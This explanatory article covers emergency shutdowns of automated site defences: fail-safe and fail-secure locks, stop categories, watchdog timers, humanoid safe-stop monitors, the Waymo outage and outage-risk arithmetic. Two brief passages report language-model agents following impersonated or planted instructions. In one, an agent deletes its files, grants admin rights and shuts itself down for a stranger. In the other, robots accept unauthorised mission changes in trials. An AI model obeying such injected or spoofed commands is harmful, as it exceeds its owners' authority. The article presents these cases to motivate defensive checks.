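# Switching off a site's automatic defences in an emergency, and switching them back on

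## What does it mean to switch off an automatic defence?

An automatic defence is a system that detects a threat and responds to it without waiting for a human command. A small example is a gate that locks itself when a fence sensor trips. A much larger one is the Patriot, the US Army's air and missile defence system, which in one of its modes launches missiles at incoming objects unless an operator steps in.

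Sometimes the people in charge of such a system have to stop it quickly, for example because a weapon is tracking a friendly aircraft or a patrol robot has pinned a member of staff against a wall. An emergency shutdown is a deliberate command that takes a defence out of action at once because leaving it on is dangerous. "Kill switch" is the everyday name for the device or command that causes an emergency shutdown. Hall, in *What even is an AI kill switch?* (2026), quotes the computer scientist Mark Nitzberg, who describes the ordinary meaning of the phrase as one big switch that turns off every machine in a factory. That picture suits a guarded site much less well than a factory, where nearly everything is safer once it stops.

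### The four parts

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which publishes security guidance for nuclear sites, divides site protection into detection, delay and response. For a defence that acts by itself, it helps to treat the decision whether to act as a fourth part, although the IAEA mostly counts it as the end of detection.

Detection starts with sensors, such as cameras, radar and fence sensors. Under the definitions in the IAEA's *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems at Nuclear Facilities* (2025), it ends only with an assessment of what caused the alarm, so the probability of detection is the probability of sensing multiplied by the probability of assessment. If the sensors pick up 95% of intruders and the assessment is right for 95% of those alarms, the site detects about 90% of intruders.

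At a conventional nuclear site, automated equipment sends alarms and images to a central alarm station, where operators decide how to respond (IAEA design handbook, 2021). An automatic defence gives that decision to a program, at least for some threats. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on the Patriot missile system for more than 35 years, calls its program "brittle" in *Patriot Wars* (2017), meaning that it handles unusual or ambiguous situations unreliably. Such brittleness is a large part of why anyone would want a kill switch on a weapon.

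Barriers are the fences, gates and doors that delay an intruder. The IAEA warns that every barrier gives way eventually, and that only delay after detection helps the guards. If an intruder spends an hour cutting through a wall unnoticed, the guards gain no time to respond.

Response is whatever confronts the intruder, whether guards or a machine. The IAEA measures it by the probability of interruption, which is the chance that responders reach the intruder before the act is complete, and the probability of neutralization, which is the chance that they can then stop the intruder or force a retreat. Two guards who reach ten armed attackers in time have interrupted them but are unlikely to neutralize them.

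These parts can be switched off separately. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Electronic Security Systems* (2025) covers intrusion detection, access control and video surveillance in separate chapters, and a stop command could stop one of these and leave the others running. An order to switch off the defences therefore has to specify which ones.

### Machines that work and machines that guard

A robot that welds car doors and a robot that patrols a fence may share motors, batteries and much of their software, but people lose different things when they stop. Stopping the welding robot ends the danger from its movement, and the owner loses some production. The patrol robot also stops being a danger when it stops moving, but a stretch of fence is then unguarded. Someone outside may be waiting for that, or may even have staged the emergency to cause it.

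Stopping a machine usually makes it harmless, but not always. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) contrasts an escalator, which anyone can generally stop safely, with a chemical plant, where an abrupt halt can release heat and pressure that the running process contained. The paper also describes a hypothetical case closer to the guard's situation, in which an AI agent diverts electricity away from the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Halting the agent works, but the plants take days to recover, and people go on suffering because they have nothing else to drink. People behind a guarded fence depend on the guard continuously, as that population depends on its water supply.

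The off period is the time from the shutdown until the defence is fully working again. During this period, a site uses compensatory measures, which are temporary substitutes, such as extra guards, for a defence that is out of service. They are routine in the nuclear industry. In *Methodology for Risk Informed Assessment of Physical Security Compensatory Measures*, Yadav (2026) gives a figure of more than roughly 2,000 hours a year at a single facility for degraded or inoperable security equipment, but does not say how he counts the hours. He writes that the traditional response is to post guards immediately. His examples are failed or degraded fences, cameras and sensors, whereas an emergency shutdown could disable much more than that in a second.

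### The states between on and off

"Off" covers several different conditions, and anyone about to walk up to a stopped machine needs to know which one it is in.

| State | Is it watching? | What must happen before it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Yes | Nothing more; a person can only halt it |
| Human-approved | Yes | A person approves each action |
| Standby | Yes | One more command |
| Stopped but powered | Possibly | A reset, then a restart, and re-arming if it can act against people, vehicles or aircraft |
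| Without power | No, unless it has a backup supply | Power returns, then the steps its design requires |
| Permanently disabled | No | Repair or replacement |

The Patriot has both states at the top of the table. In semi-automatic mode, it does not fire until an operator authorises the engagement. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator halts it. Hawley calls the first kind of control "in-the-loop" and the second "on-the-loop". If the operator is distracted or cut off, the Patriot does not fire in semi-automatic mode but does in automatic mode.

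A system on standby has power and is monitoring, but cannot act until someone gives one more command. Standby is easy to confuse with human approval, under which each action needs its own permission. The command that ends standby may release a fully automatic system, which then acts without further permission. This kind of misunderstanding led a Patriot unit to shoot down a US Navy jet in 2003.

A machine that is stopped but powered is still under a stop command, though its computer and sensors may well be running. (Machine-safety standards categorise stops by when they cut the power.) Restarting it takes two separate commands. A reset cancels the stop command and should permit a restart without causing one. The restart then sets the machine working again. Re-arming is a further step that restores a defence's ability to act against people, vehicles or aircraft. An operator could restart a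 patrol robot and let it drive its rounds and send back pictures without re-arming it until much later.

A defence may lose power because somebody cut the supply or because the supply failed. Some designs also shut down when a signal is missing, whether somebody stopped it or it failed to arrive. Hall reports Nitzberg's suggestion that AI chips in data centres should operate only if they receive a message every minute. A keep-alive signal like this would be attractive for a weapon because the weapon would stop if it lost contact with its supervisors. However, it would also shut the weapon down every time the radio link broke.

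No command can switch a permanently disabled defence back on, because the parts or data it needs are gone. It stays off until someone repairs or replaces it.

### One door, two ways to fail

When the power fails, an electric lock on a door between a public corridor and a laboratory unlocks if it is fail-safe and stays locked if it is fail-secure. More generally, a fault or loss of power leaves a fail-safe system in the state least likely to injure people, and leaves a fail-secure system with its protection in place.

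People inside can usually still walk out through a fail-secure door. *Fail Safe vs. Fail Secure Electronic Locksets* (2020), a bulletin from the US National Institutes of Health, applies both terms to the outside of the door, where someone is trying to get in. A fail-secure door is a bigger problem for rescuers, who need an override key or tools to enter. Some high-security doors also stay locked from the inside until someone presents credentials, and these do force a choice between trapping people and letting thieves in.

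A magnetic lock holds the door shut only while current flows, so it is normally fail-safe. The U.S. Department of Defense's *UFC 4-021-02NF* (2006), design criteria that have since been replaced, warned that a power cut could therefore leave an unstaffed site unsecured until security staff arrived or power returned. The NIH wants fail-secure locks on all doors to high-value or hazardous areas, including laboratories that contain dangerous organisms, as long as people can still get out.

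Fire safety conflicts with keeping doors locked. Under a building-code provision that the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) reproduces, the exit hardware on certain electrically locked doors must itself cut the power to the lock and open the door at once, so that nobody has to wait for a computer to release it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) faced the same conflict in 1984, when it had a multidisciplinary group examine whether locked doors and barriers at nuclear plants endangered the plants and their staff.

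The technical meaning of "fail-safe" is much narrower than the everyday one, which is roughly "cannot go wrong", and a fail-safe gate can be a security disaster. Calling a whole site fail-safe or fail-secure also makes little sense, because the same site may rightly have a weapon that cannot fire without power and a gate that stays locked without it.

### Two opposite errors

A shutdown switch can fail to stop the defence when an authorised person orders it to, or stop it when no authorised person has given the order. An unwanted stop is a nuisance in most factories, but at a guarded site it leaves a gap in protection, so the designer cannot simply make the switch as easy to trigger as possible.

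Perez finds a version of this problem in the red stop button beside an escalator. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the machine, and he died ten days later. Perez reports no fault in the button, but because no rider pressed it, it helped the man no more than a broken one would have. Anyone can also press the button for no reason, and the sudden stop can make riders fall. Washington's transit authority once kept its escalator buttons unpublicised for fear of pranksters, which made needless stops rarer but also made it more likely that nobody would press the button in an emergency. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider.

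Software can also be stopped when it shouldn't be. Perez recounts a case in which a stranger gave himself the same display name as an AI agent's owner. The agent followed his instructions, deleting its files, giving him administrator rights and shutting itself down. It would have passed a test of whether it obeys a stop command, but it had no reliable way to check who was giving the command.

Whether a failed stop command is worse than an unnecessary shutdown depends on the part of the defence. If a weapon is about to fire on a friendly aircraft, a failed stop command can kill people within seconds, while switching the weapon off unnecessarily for a few minutes may do no harm. For a perimeter gate, the unnecessary shutdown may well be worse. A single rule for the whole site will probably be wrong for at least one of them.

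### The example site

The example site is invented and uses round numbers to make the arithmetic easy. Invented sites are normal in this field. Yadav, for example, tries his method on a hypothetical nuclear plant called Lone Pine. Operators of real sites have good reason to keep their figures confidential, and the IAEA counts confidentiality among the things that might deter an attacker.

The site has a fence with sensors, gates with electric locks, several patrol robots and one supervised weapon, which can fire by itself while an officer watches and can halt it. Five officers hold keys to the controls. When everything is on, the defences fail against 1% of attacks. This assumption is generous, because if stopping an attack takes four independent steps (sensing, assessment, interruption and neutralization), each step has to work about 99.75% of the time to give 99% overall.

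An intruder needs eight minutes to get through the gates when they are locked and two minutes when they are unlocked. Guards arrive six minutes after the first alarm. In *Physical Protection System Design*, a set of training slides from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, Aragon (2013) describes the principle of timely detection, which requires the response time to be shorter than the time the intruder still needs after the first detection. If the alarm sounds as the intruder starts on a locked gate, the guards arrive with two minutes to spare. If the gates are unlocked, the guards arrive four minutes too late, even if every sensor works and their response is as fast as before.

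Aragon also defines a critical detection point, the last point on the intruder's path at which an alarm still brings the guards in time. At the example site, the intruder reaches this point just under two minutes after beginning if the gates are locked, but there is no such point if they are unlocked.

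## How does an emergency shutdown work, and what state does it leave behind?

Suppose the supervised weapon at the example site starts tracking a contractor who has wandered off the path. The officer watching it presses the emergency stop. Several devices connect the button to the weapon, and all of them have to work to prevent it from firing.

### From the button to the brakes

Safety engineers treat a stop as a chain of detection, evaluation and reaction. Detection here means picking up the demand for a stop, not spotting an intruder. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) compare two such chains, one for an ordinary machine and one for a walking robot, in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*. They all work at Siemens, which sells much of the equipment.

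In the ordinary chain, the button signals over two channels, and an input module compares them to catch a fault in either one. The signal goes to a safety controller, a computer that checks itself for faults. The controller latches the stop, meaning it stays in force until someone resets it, even after the officer lets go of the button. The controller then opens two contactors, heavy-duty switches in the motors' power supply. Either contactor can cut the power alone, so the stop still works if one sticks closed.

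When the power goes off, the machine coasts to a halt or a brake stops it. Many industrial brakes use springs to clamp on and electricity to release, so losing power engages them.

The controller also monitors the two contactors and can report that they opened. A message that the power is off confirms only that these switches opened, so an officer still needs a speed sensor, a camera or a colleague with a clear view to know that the machine has stopped moving.

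Ding and colleagues cite a Siemens calculation that the ordinary chain fails dangerously 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ times an hour, or about once in 15,500 years of continuous service. Siemens based the calculation on failure data for the components and assumed that somebody presses the button. As Perez notes, the international standard for emergency stops requires that one human action be enough to start the stop, which then overrides every other function. But people have to recognise the danger first. At a DuPont plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, alarms indicated high pressure, and the operators blamed a long-standing problem with condensed water. The real cause was a toxic chemical, and its release killed four workers.

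Most of the delay in a stop is mechanical. In the walking robot's work area, a light curtain (a row of beams across the open side) detects a person in 11 milliseconds, and the electronics and wireless link bring the total to about 0.12 seconds at worst. The robot then takes between 0.3 and 1 second to stop moving. A person walking at 1.6 metres a second, the speed the relevant standard assumes, covers about 1.8 metres in the worst case of 1.1 seconds. The light curtain therefore has to stand at least that far from the danger, and further if the robot might be walking towards the curtain.

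A weapon's firing circuit has no momentum, so cutting it works almost at once, even if the turret goes on swinging for a moment.

### How abruptly to stop

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. A category 0 stop removes power immediately. In a category 1 stop, the machine slows down under control, then loses power once it has stopped. A category 2 stop is also controlled, but the power stays on afterwards. Only categories 0 and 1 are acceptable for an emergency stop, because a motor that still has power can move.

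MiR's *Types of stop*, a support page from a maker of wheeled factory robots, describes stops that correspond loosely to these categories. A normal stop leaves all the moving parts connected to the power supply, much as in category 2. Pressing the emergency button cuts the power to all of them, as in category 0, and someone must then release the button and press another one before the robot can move. A protective stop happens automatically when a laser scanner detects something in the robot's path, and it clears itself two seconds after the object has gone.

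MiR warns that its emergency buttons are not designed for frequent use, and that a worn button may fail to stop the robot. Operators should use the software for ordinary stops. A site should probably drill its officers on the real buttons, but it will then have to inspect and replace the buttons more often.

The weapon at the example site could reasonably use category 0 for the firing circuit and category 1 for the turret, so that a heavy gun does not swing freely. Its cameras need not stop. *ARC-2* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a company's proposal for supervising robots after deployment, distinguishes withdrawing a machine's authority from physically stopping it. Under this scheme, a collision, excessive force or a sudden exit from the permitted area leads straight to a stopping procedure, while some other faults only narrow what the robot may do. An officer who is worried about the weapon's decisions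 but sees no immediate danger could likewise withdraw its permission to fire and leave it on standby with its cameras running.

### When the signal goes quiet

A watchdog is a timer that stops a machine unless fresh signals keep resetting the timer. The keep-alive message for AI chips described in the previous section would work this way, with one message a minute. The watchdog on the Siemens group's robot allows at most 192 milliseconds between signals.

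Ding and colleagues tested it by breaking the connection in four ways, three times each: they switched off the wireless access point, disconnected its antenna, disconnected its cable and stopped the safety controller. In all twelve trials, the robot came to a balanced standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds and never fell. The results are encouraging, but twelve trials are too few to rule out a failure rate of about one in five.

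Long before computers, railways treated a missing signal as a reason to stop. Train crews used to clip small explosive charges, called detonators, to the rail to warn the next driver of an obstruction. Perez found that the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book required a driver who heard a detonator go off, and then saw no further signal, to treat that absence as a danger signal.

The same principle can expose faults that nobody has thought of. Perez describes malware, discovered in 2017, that targeted the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Investigators found it only because it accidentally made the controllers shut the plant down.

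A short limit on the timer stops the machine sooner after a real failure, but also stops it during every brief loss of radio contact. Ding and colleagues could choose a short limit because their robot stayed in an area of 3 by 1.5 metres with a single access point. A patrol robot circling a fence needs a longer limit because it passes from one access point to the next. If it drives at 1.5 metres a second and the timer allows two seconds, it will travel three metres without supervision before it begins to brake. The rate of needless stops matters a good deal for a guard robot, but the Siemens group has left it to a later study.

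### Simple, sequenced, networked, distributed

Perez distinguishes four kinds of stop. An escalator's emergency button is an example of a simple stop, because the danger is visible, anyone may press the button, and stopping is usually safe. Even so, escalators have a gentler way to stop when there is no emergency, and Washington's could slow to a halt within 60 inches.

A sequenced stop has to follow a set order, as in the chemical plant from the previous section. Trained operators carry it out under written procedures. Under US workplace-safety law, even when a court orders a halt because of imminent danger, the order must let the operator close the plant down "in a safe and orderly manner".

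When machines are networked, stopping one changes what is safe for the others. A stationary train, for example, is an obstacle to the train behind it. The passenger alarm on current British trains therefore applies the brakes at a platform, but between stations it only alerts the driver, who can carry on to the next platform. At Holland Park station in London in 2013, smoke filled a carriage and passengers pulled the alarm. The alarm worked as designed, but nobody told them so and the doors stayed shut. About thirteen people, some of them children, climbed out from the ends of the carriages onto the track. A site's kill switch also needs to respond visibly, because an officer who presses it and sees nothing happen may well try something riskier.

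When an AI agent works across several companies' systems, the developer, the company using the agent and the operator of the computers can each halt only part of it. Perez calls this problem the distributed stop.

The example site contains more than one of these. A single patrol robot needs only a simple stop. The whole site needs a sequenced stop that shuts down the weapon first. If the gates unlocked for an evacuation while the weapon was still in automatic mode, staff would run out in front of a gun that could fire at them. The site is also a network, since a robot that halts in a gateway can block the guards on their way to replace it. It is not distributed as long as the five officers control everything from the site. If the patrol robots took their orders from a supplier's cloud service, the supplier's program could keep sending them orders after the officers had halted them.

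An "everything off" button is therefore a poor design if it cuts all the power at once. A button that starts the right shutdown sequence is better, although a sequence takes longer to build and test, and one stuck step can hold up the rest.

### What the command does not reach

Stopping the weapon at the example site prevents further shots but does not affect any already fired. Likewise, switching off a missile launcher prevents further launches, but a missile in flight has its own fuel and will come down somewhere. Some missiles can destroy themselves on command, but that command is separate from the shutdown and uses a separate link, and the debris still falls. If a missile depends on a ground radar for guidance, cutting the power to that radar could make matters worse.

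When the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, its order took effect immediately but let aircraft already in flight complete their "soonest planned landing", Perez reports. A sensible shutdown procedure for a weapon would likewise specify what should happen to anything already launched.

Instructions already sent are easier to overlook. Perez points out that a halted AI agent leaves behind scheduled tasks and sent messages, and that a clean stop has to deal with each one. Suppose the weapon's controller at the example site has already ordered the gates to lock and two patrol robots to drive to the north fence. Halting the controller cancels neither order, so the robots will still arrive at the fence and the gates will stay locked, possibly with the contractor on the wrong side. The control room needs a list of outstanding orders and a way to cancel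 them.

A robot that is out of radio contact carries on with its last instruction unless it has a watchdog. The watchdog should stop it, but the robot cannot report that it has stopped. Until somebody goes and looks, the officers have to assume that it is still moving, and anyone they send should approach it as if it were.

### When cutting the power does the harm

On the evening of 5 July 2013, an engineer parked a freight train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above the town of Lac-Mégantic in Quebec. He set too few hand brakes to hold it, so the train also depended on its air brakes, which needed a running locomotive to keep up their pressure. Later that night the lead locomotive caught fire. Firefighters shut off its fuel and switched off the electrical breakers in the cab, as the railway's instructions directed. With the locomotive off, air slowly leaked from the brakes.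 Just before 1 a.m. the train began to roll, and it derailed in the centre of the town, where fire and explosions killed 47 people.

Perez uses the disaster to show that regulators must consider the state a machine is left in when it is stopped. The firefighters followed the instructions for making a burning locomotive safe, but this removed what was holding the train in place. Before anyone cuts the power to a machine, they need to know what the power is holding up, holding back or cooling. A patrol robot on a ramp, for example, may roll away when its power is cut unless its brakes clamp on without electricity.

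A walking robot stays upright only by constantly correcting its balance, so a category 0 stop makes it fall over, perhaps onto the person the stop was meant to protect. Ding and colleagues therefore define the robot's safe state as standing still and balanced. It needs power and working sensors and software to stay in that state.

The researchers tried this with a Unitree G1, a commercially available humanoid robot, which moved a one-inch cube along a conveyor. The light curtain, the button and the safety controller were ordinary equipment that engineers can assess by established methods. To carry out the controller's stop command, a normal machine has two contactors with a calculated failure rate, but the humanoid relies on a wireless message and its maker's balancing software, for which nobody has established a failure rate. The paper claims no safety certification for the complete system.

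A sudden stop can knock a humanoid robot off balance, so stopping harder is not necessarily safer. If the command arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot generally has to finish the step first. Ding and colleagues cautiously compare the result to a category 1 stop, but category 1 ends with the power off, and this robot needs power for as long as it stands. If nobody ever cuts the power, the stop looks more like category 2, which is not acceptable for emergencies.

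### Can the robot stop safely from here?

It would help to know in advance when stopping is dangerous. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, trained a neural network to predict, moment by moment, whether a Unitree G1 could stop safely from its current posture.

The researchers gave the robot a fixed stopping routine, which brings it to an upright stance with its arms in a set position. They then recorded the robot picking up an object from a conveyor, carrying it and putting it down. For selected moments in those recordings, they set up the same posture in a simulator and ran the stopping routine. They labelled a moment safe if the simulated robot reached the final stance and unsafe if it fell or hit something. The network learned from these labels to estimate the probability that a stop would succeed, and the operator chooses how high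 that probability must be.

Simulating a whole stop for every label takes a lot of computation, and most moments are uninteresting. The researchers' method, PRISM, repeatedly checks which moments the network misjudges and takes more samples from similar ones. In simulation, a network trained on 7,339 moments chosen this way recognised 87.9% of the unsafe moments in the test, compared with 78.3% for one trained on a similar number of evenly spaced moments. With even spacing, it took 12,564 moments to reach a similar rate, 89.2%.

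The network recognised 94.1% of unsafe moments and 70.0% of safe ones in recordings of five real-robot runs not used in its training, so it missed about one unsafe moment in seventeen and gave false warnings for three safe moments in ten. Even spacing did almost as well on unsafe moments (93.3%) and better on safe ones (77.3%), but used two-thirds more data.

According to the simulator, pressing the button would have been unsafe at about 35% of the evenly spaced moments taken from the real robot's runs. The stopping routine does not account for the surroundings, and the typical failure was an arm hitting something while the legs stood still. So the network was probably learning more about where the conveyor was than about balance, and its accuracy may not carry over to a robot patrolling a yard. When the researchers raised the floor friction in the simulator, the network detected only 74.7%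 of unsafe moments, down from 88.8%.

The operator can make the monitor stricter. At the strictest setting tested in simulation, it recognised 99.38% of unsafe moments but only 62.05% of safe ones. (The first figure comes from the paper's table; the text gives 99.73%.) Sun and colleagues argue that more than 99% satisfies the requirements of Safety Integrity Level 2, a grade that limits how often a safety function may fail dangerously. This is hard to accept because the grade applies to the whole safety function, including its hardware and how its software was developed, and the real robot's 94.1% is below their 99% threshold. Three of the paper's seven authors also wrote the Siemens feasibility study, which says that a monitor of this kind does not by itself supply the evidence for certification.

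Still, a rough warning is useful because a patrol robot could use it to avoid postures from which it cannot stop, or to stop before it enters one. Neither option helps if the robot is already in such a posture when the officer presses the button. Sun and colleagues suggest a recovery routine that would first return the robot to a posture from which it can stop, but they have not built it. A site that can use wheeled robots for its patrols avoids most of this problem.

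### Which way should each part fail?

The table sets out both failures for each part of the example site.

| Part | If it fails open or stops | If it fails shut or continues | Who is harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | Intruders get through in two minutes instead of eight | People cannot leave and rescuers cannot enter | Open: people and property inside. Shut: anyone in a fire or needing an ambulance |
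| Fence sensors | Intruders cross without an alarm | Alarms sound with nobody there | Silent: people and property inside. Sounding: guards sent out for nothing, and later everyone, if they stop believing the alarms |
| Patrol robot | A stretch of fence has no patrol, and the robot may block a route | It drives on without supervision and may hit or pin someone | Stopped: people relying on the patrol or the route. Moving: anyone nearby |
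| Weapon | Attackers face one defence fewer | It may fire at staff, visitors or friendly aircraft | Stopped: the people it protects. Firing: anyone it mistakes for an attacker |

The weapon should become unable to fire whenever it loses power or contact with its supervisor. The argument for letting it keep firing is strongest for an air-defence battery under attack, where the people beneath it could die if it stopped. Even there, a backup power supply and a second communication link seem better than a weapon that keeps firing when nobody can halt it.

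Losing the signal from any part of the fence should trigger an alarm, so that a guard goes to check when a cable is cut or a sensor fails. If the whole fence loses power, the alarms for every section will go off at once and the guards will not know where to go, but they will know that the fence has stopped working.

The gates are harder because people need to get out. US building codes generally require exits to open from the inside without a key or special knowledge. Some buildings are allowed to use a lock that holds an exit shut for 15 seconds while an alarm sounds, if it releases immediately in a fire or a power cut. These rules mostly concern people leaving, so a site can often satisfy them and still keep strangers out. At the example site, the pedestrian gates could be fail-secure, with free exit from the inside and an override key for the fire brigade. The vehicle gate could then stay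 shut in both directions if there is a pedestrian gate beside it.

The US Code of Federal Regulations' *Safety/security interface requirements for nuclear power reactors* (2009), usually cited as 10 CFR 73.58, apply to every operating power reactor. Before changing the plant, its condition or its security, the operator must assess whether the change could harm safety, security or the site's emergency plan. This covers planned and unplanned changes, including maintenance, new procedures and restrictions on access. If the operator finds a possible conflict, it must tell the appropriate staff and take action to compensate for or reduce the conflict.

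The rule usefully makes the operator look for conflicts between safety and security, but it does not rank either above the other, which leaves the hard choice to the site. An emergency shutdown also takes effect too quickly for anyone to assess it at the time, so a site that wanted to follow the rule's logic would have to decide months earlier what each switch turns off, which doors open as a result and where the extra guards will stand.

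A system can also take a middle course between failing open and failing shut by refusing ordinary commands but keeping a few emergency actions available. Many lifts, for example, go to a set floor and ignore the call buttons when the fire alarm sounds, but a firefighter with the right key can still operate them. Similarly, a patrol robot that can no longer check who is giving it orders could refuse to start a new patrol but still obey an order to stop, back away or release someone it has pinned. The emergency actions should be limited to those that would do little harm if a stranger ordered them, which rules out unlocking the main gate but probably allows stopping one robot.

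*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) proposes a related arrangement for robots directed by a language model. One check tests whether a signed mission permits the action, and a separate check tests whether the action is physically safe. The robot acts only if the action passes both. In 240 trials with planted instructions, the language models went along with an unauthorised change 109 times, and the first check blocked all 109. Chepuri and Srivastava call these results preliminary. A guard robot's mission would have to permit the emergency actions from the beginning, because a strict check will otherwise block an unexpected order to let go of somebody, just as it would block an order to drive to the wrong building.

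### The robotaxis in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and put out the traffic lights. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, programs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes asks a remote worker for confirmation before it crosses. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced these requests as a precaution early in the service, and they had worked well in smaller power cuts. This time so many cars asked at once that a backlog built up, and cars stood in the road waiting for an answer. The power cut also knocked out mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), raising the further worry that cars could lose contact with the remote staff altogether.

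Accounts of the whole fleet freezing are exaggerated, since Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reported more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but Jacobs, in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*, gives the company's Bay Area fleet as just over 800. The authority's figure probably counts stops, and some cars must have stopped several times. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation, reports almost 1,600 stops of two minutes or longer.

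That was still enough to do harm. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. SFCTA reports that one car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and that others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. City dispatchers called Waymo 31 times and spent almost three hours on the phone, according to GSMinfo.

Waymo's cars stopped in two ways that day. By default, an uncertain car waited where it was, often in a junction. This is reasonable for one car on a quiet street, but bad for hundreds of cars in a city full of emergency vehicles. Waymo also suspended the service and commanded the cars to pull over and park, so that it could bring them back to their depots in groups. The parked cars were much less likely to be in an ambulance's way than those that had stopped by default. Service resumed a day later, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco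 outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026).

The patrol robots at the example site could fail in the same way. If the radio fails, all their watchdog timers will run out within moments of each other, and each robot will stop wherever it is, including in gateways and on the fire brigade's route. A robot could instead drive itself to a marked parking place when it loses contact, but it would then be moving unsupervised at a dangerous time. A compromise would be to let it clear a gateway at walking pace, provided its own sensors show the path is empty, and then stop. If the robots are designed to ask for help when they are unsure, the site also needs enough people to answer them all at once. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, made a similar point about Waymo, telling Cyprus Mail that the government should make sure there is backup remote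 support for a catastrophic failure.

Operators can stop the machines in stages when they have enough warning of an emergency. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026) describes how Waymo tracked a storm in advance, reduced its fleet, and then paused the service at around 11 a.m. Even so, one car blocked a flooded junction and another broke down.

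## How dangerous is a site while its defences are off?

While the defences are off, an attack they would normally stop may succeed. Keeping this period short reduces the danger, but simple arithmetic suggests that who finds out the defences are off can matter more than how long they are off.

### If attacks come at random

Let p be the share of attacks that succeed when the defences are on, and f the fraction of the year that the defences spend off. Assume that an attack is equally likely at any moment, and that every attack during the off period succeeds. A fraction 1 − f of the attacks then meets working defences, and a share p of those succeed. The remaining fraction f meets no defences, and all of those succeed. The share of all attacks that succeeds is therefore

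p(1 − f) + f

The example site's defences fail against 1% of attacks. If they are off for 24 hours a year, the fraction of time they are off, f, is 24/8,760, or about 0.27%, and about 1.27% of attacks succeed. If they are off for seven days a year, about 2.9% succeed.

These are shares of attacks, so the yearly risk also depends on how often anyone attacks. If a site is attacked once every twenty years on average, an attack succeeds about once in 2,000 years when the defences are never off, and about once in 1,570 years when they are off for 24 hours a year. That seems a modest increase in risk for being able to stop a weapon that is about to shoot a contractor. Those 24 hours, though, account for more than a fifth of the successful attacks, despite being less than 0.3% of the year.

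### If some attackers wait

A thief who knows that the fence sensors will be off on Tuesday has no reason to come on Monday. Let a be the share of attackers who wait for the off period and always succeed in it. The others still come at random, so the share that succeeds is

a + (1 − a)(p(1 − f) + f)

If a is 10% and the defences are off for 24 hours, about 11% of attacks succeed. With one attack every twenty years, one succeeds about once in 180 years instead of once in 1,570. The table gives the results for other values, with p still at 1%.

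| Time off in a year | Nobody waits | 1% of attackers wait | 10% of attackers wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.01% | 2.0% | 10.9% |
| 24 hours | 1.27% | 2.3% | 11.1% |
| 7 days | 2.9% | 3.9% | 12.6% |

If 10% of attackers wait for an outage, cutting it from 24 hours to one hour barely changes the result. Keeping the outage secret from nine out of ten of those attackers reduces the result from 11.1% to 2.3%. Each additional 1% of attackers who wait does about as much harm as leaving the defences off for another three and a half days.

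The formula behind this comparison simplifies by treating a and f as independent, but a longer outage gives word more time to spread and attackers more time to travel. Someone who needs a day to prepare cannot exploit a one-hour outage, so the one-hour row overstates the danger unless the attackers are already nearby. Keeping an outage short is worthwhile mostly because fewer people can find out in time to exploit it.

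The formula also keeps the number of attacks fixed. If news of an outage attracts people who would otherwise never have tried, the site faces more attacks and a higher share of them succeed. The formula further assumes that attackers who come at random do so independently of the emergency, but a fire or a riot may both cause the shutdown and bring people to the site.

Secrecy does not help against an attacker who staged the emergency, because that person already knows the defences are off. It also helps little against insiders. At the example site, the five officers, the guards on duty and probably a maintenance contractor would all know within minutes. The best protection against these people is to shut down as little as possible.

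### The missing four minutes

The assumption that every attack in the off period succeeds is about right for a shutdown that unlocks the gates. The example site still has its guards, but in that case they arrive four minutes too late.

If a shutdown stops only the weapon, the gates stay locked, the sensors still work, and the guards still arrive with two minutes to spare. They have less firepower to support them, so they may interrupt the intruder without being able to neutralize the threat. Some attacks that would otherwise have failed will succeed, but far from all of them, so it is too pessimistic to assume that every attack will.

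Losing the fence sensors is dangerous even when the gates are locked, because the guards may learn of an intruder too late. Getting through a gate takes eight minutes. If a passing employee first sees the intruder after five, the guards, who take six minutes to arrive, get there three minutes after the intruder is through.

A site that has to unlock its gates needs to make up a little more than four minutes. It can slow the intruder down, detect the intruder further out, or bring the guards closer. If a lorry parked across the gateway adds three minutes to the intruder's task, the guards arrive a minute late. If the guards instead move to a nearer post, cutting their response from six minutes to four, they arrive two minutes late. With both measures, they arrive with a minute to spare. The lorry must also leave room for people to get out on foot, and someone has to be ready to move it for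 an ambulance.

### What a substitute has to do

eCFR's *Requirements for physical protection of licensed activities in nuclear power reactors* (10 CFR 73.55) requires US nuclear power plants to be able to detect, assess, interdict and neutralize threats "at all times", up to a level of attack that the regulations define. When security equipment fails or degrades, a plant must therefore put a compensatory measure in its place, such as a lorry parked across a gateway. The rule also sets the legal standard for these measures.

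The substitute must provide protection equivalent to what was lost, and the plant must have it working within a time set in its security plans. The plant must work out these measures beforehand and protect the plans from unauthorised disclosure. The secrecy is sensible, because a list of substitutes and the time each one takes would help an attacker waiting for an outage.

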